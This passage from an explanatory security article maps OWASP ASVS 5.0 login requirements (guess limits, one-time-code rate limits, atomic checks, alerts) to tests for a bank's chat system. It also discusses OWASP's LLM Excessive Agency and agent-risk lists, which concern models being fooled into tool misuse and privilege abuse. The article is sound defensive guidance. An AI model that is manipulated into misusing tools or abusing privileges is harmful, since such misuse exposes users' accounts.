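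| ASVS 5.0 requirement | Matching test | What the bank still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1 and 6.3.1: document the defences against guessing, including how to prevent malicious lockouts, and apply them | The script without a model | How many tries, over what period, counted against what |
| 6.1.3 and 6.3.4: apply the same controls to every way of logging in, with no undocumented ones | Channels and other routes | Whether the channels share one count |
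| 6.6.3: limit the rate of guesses at one-time codes | Repeated requests for codes | Whether failures carry over to a new code |
| 15.4.2: check a condition and act on it in one atomic step | Simultaneous calls | How to show that no gap remains |
| 6.3.5 and 6.3.7: notify users of suspicious attempts and changed login details | The monthly alert test | How many failures trigger a notice |

The authentication chapter of OWASP's ASVS 5.0 drops the hourly limit that was in version 4.0 and sets no maximum. OWASP's *Introducing the 5.0 Release of the ASVS* (2025) explains that the new version requires companies to document their security decisions, which gives them some flexibility to suit their circumstances. This avoids applying a limit meant for passwords to six-digit codes, but it leaves more work for the reviewer. A bank could document a limit of 1,000 guesses a day and implement it exactly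 as written. The reviewer therefore has to compare the software with the document and also calculate the yearly chance of a successful guess.

At the second level, a company may text codes to a verified phone number if it explains the risks and offers a stronger alternative. The third level doesn't allow texted codes, so the bank's chat could not meet it however well its counter worked.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models, deals more directly with where to put the check. It advises developers to authorize actions in the systems behind the agent instead of relying on the model, and to check every request to those systems against security policies. The bank's scripted test shows whether it has followed this advice, though the advice doesn't specify a number of tries or a counter key.

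OWASP (2025) published a separate list of risks for agents, which includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privileges. The 2026 edition of its list for language models draws on thousands of real incidents and adds more links to the agent list (OWASP, 2026). HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the project's leaders as telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

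A reviewer can't use a list of risks to decide whether a system has passed. OWASP is also developing AISVS, a standard for AI systems modelled on ASVS, and intends every requirement in it to be testable. A testable requirement for a retry limit has to specify the number of failures, the period, the counter key and the events that clear the count.
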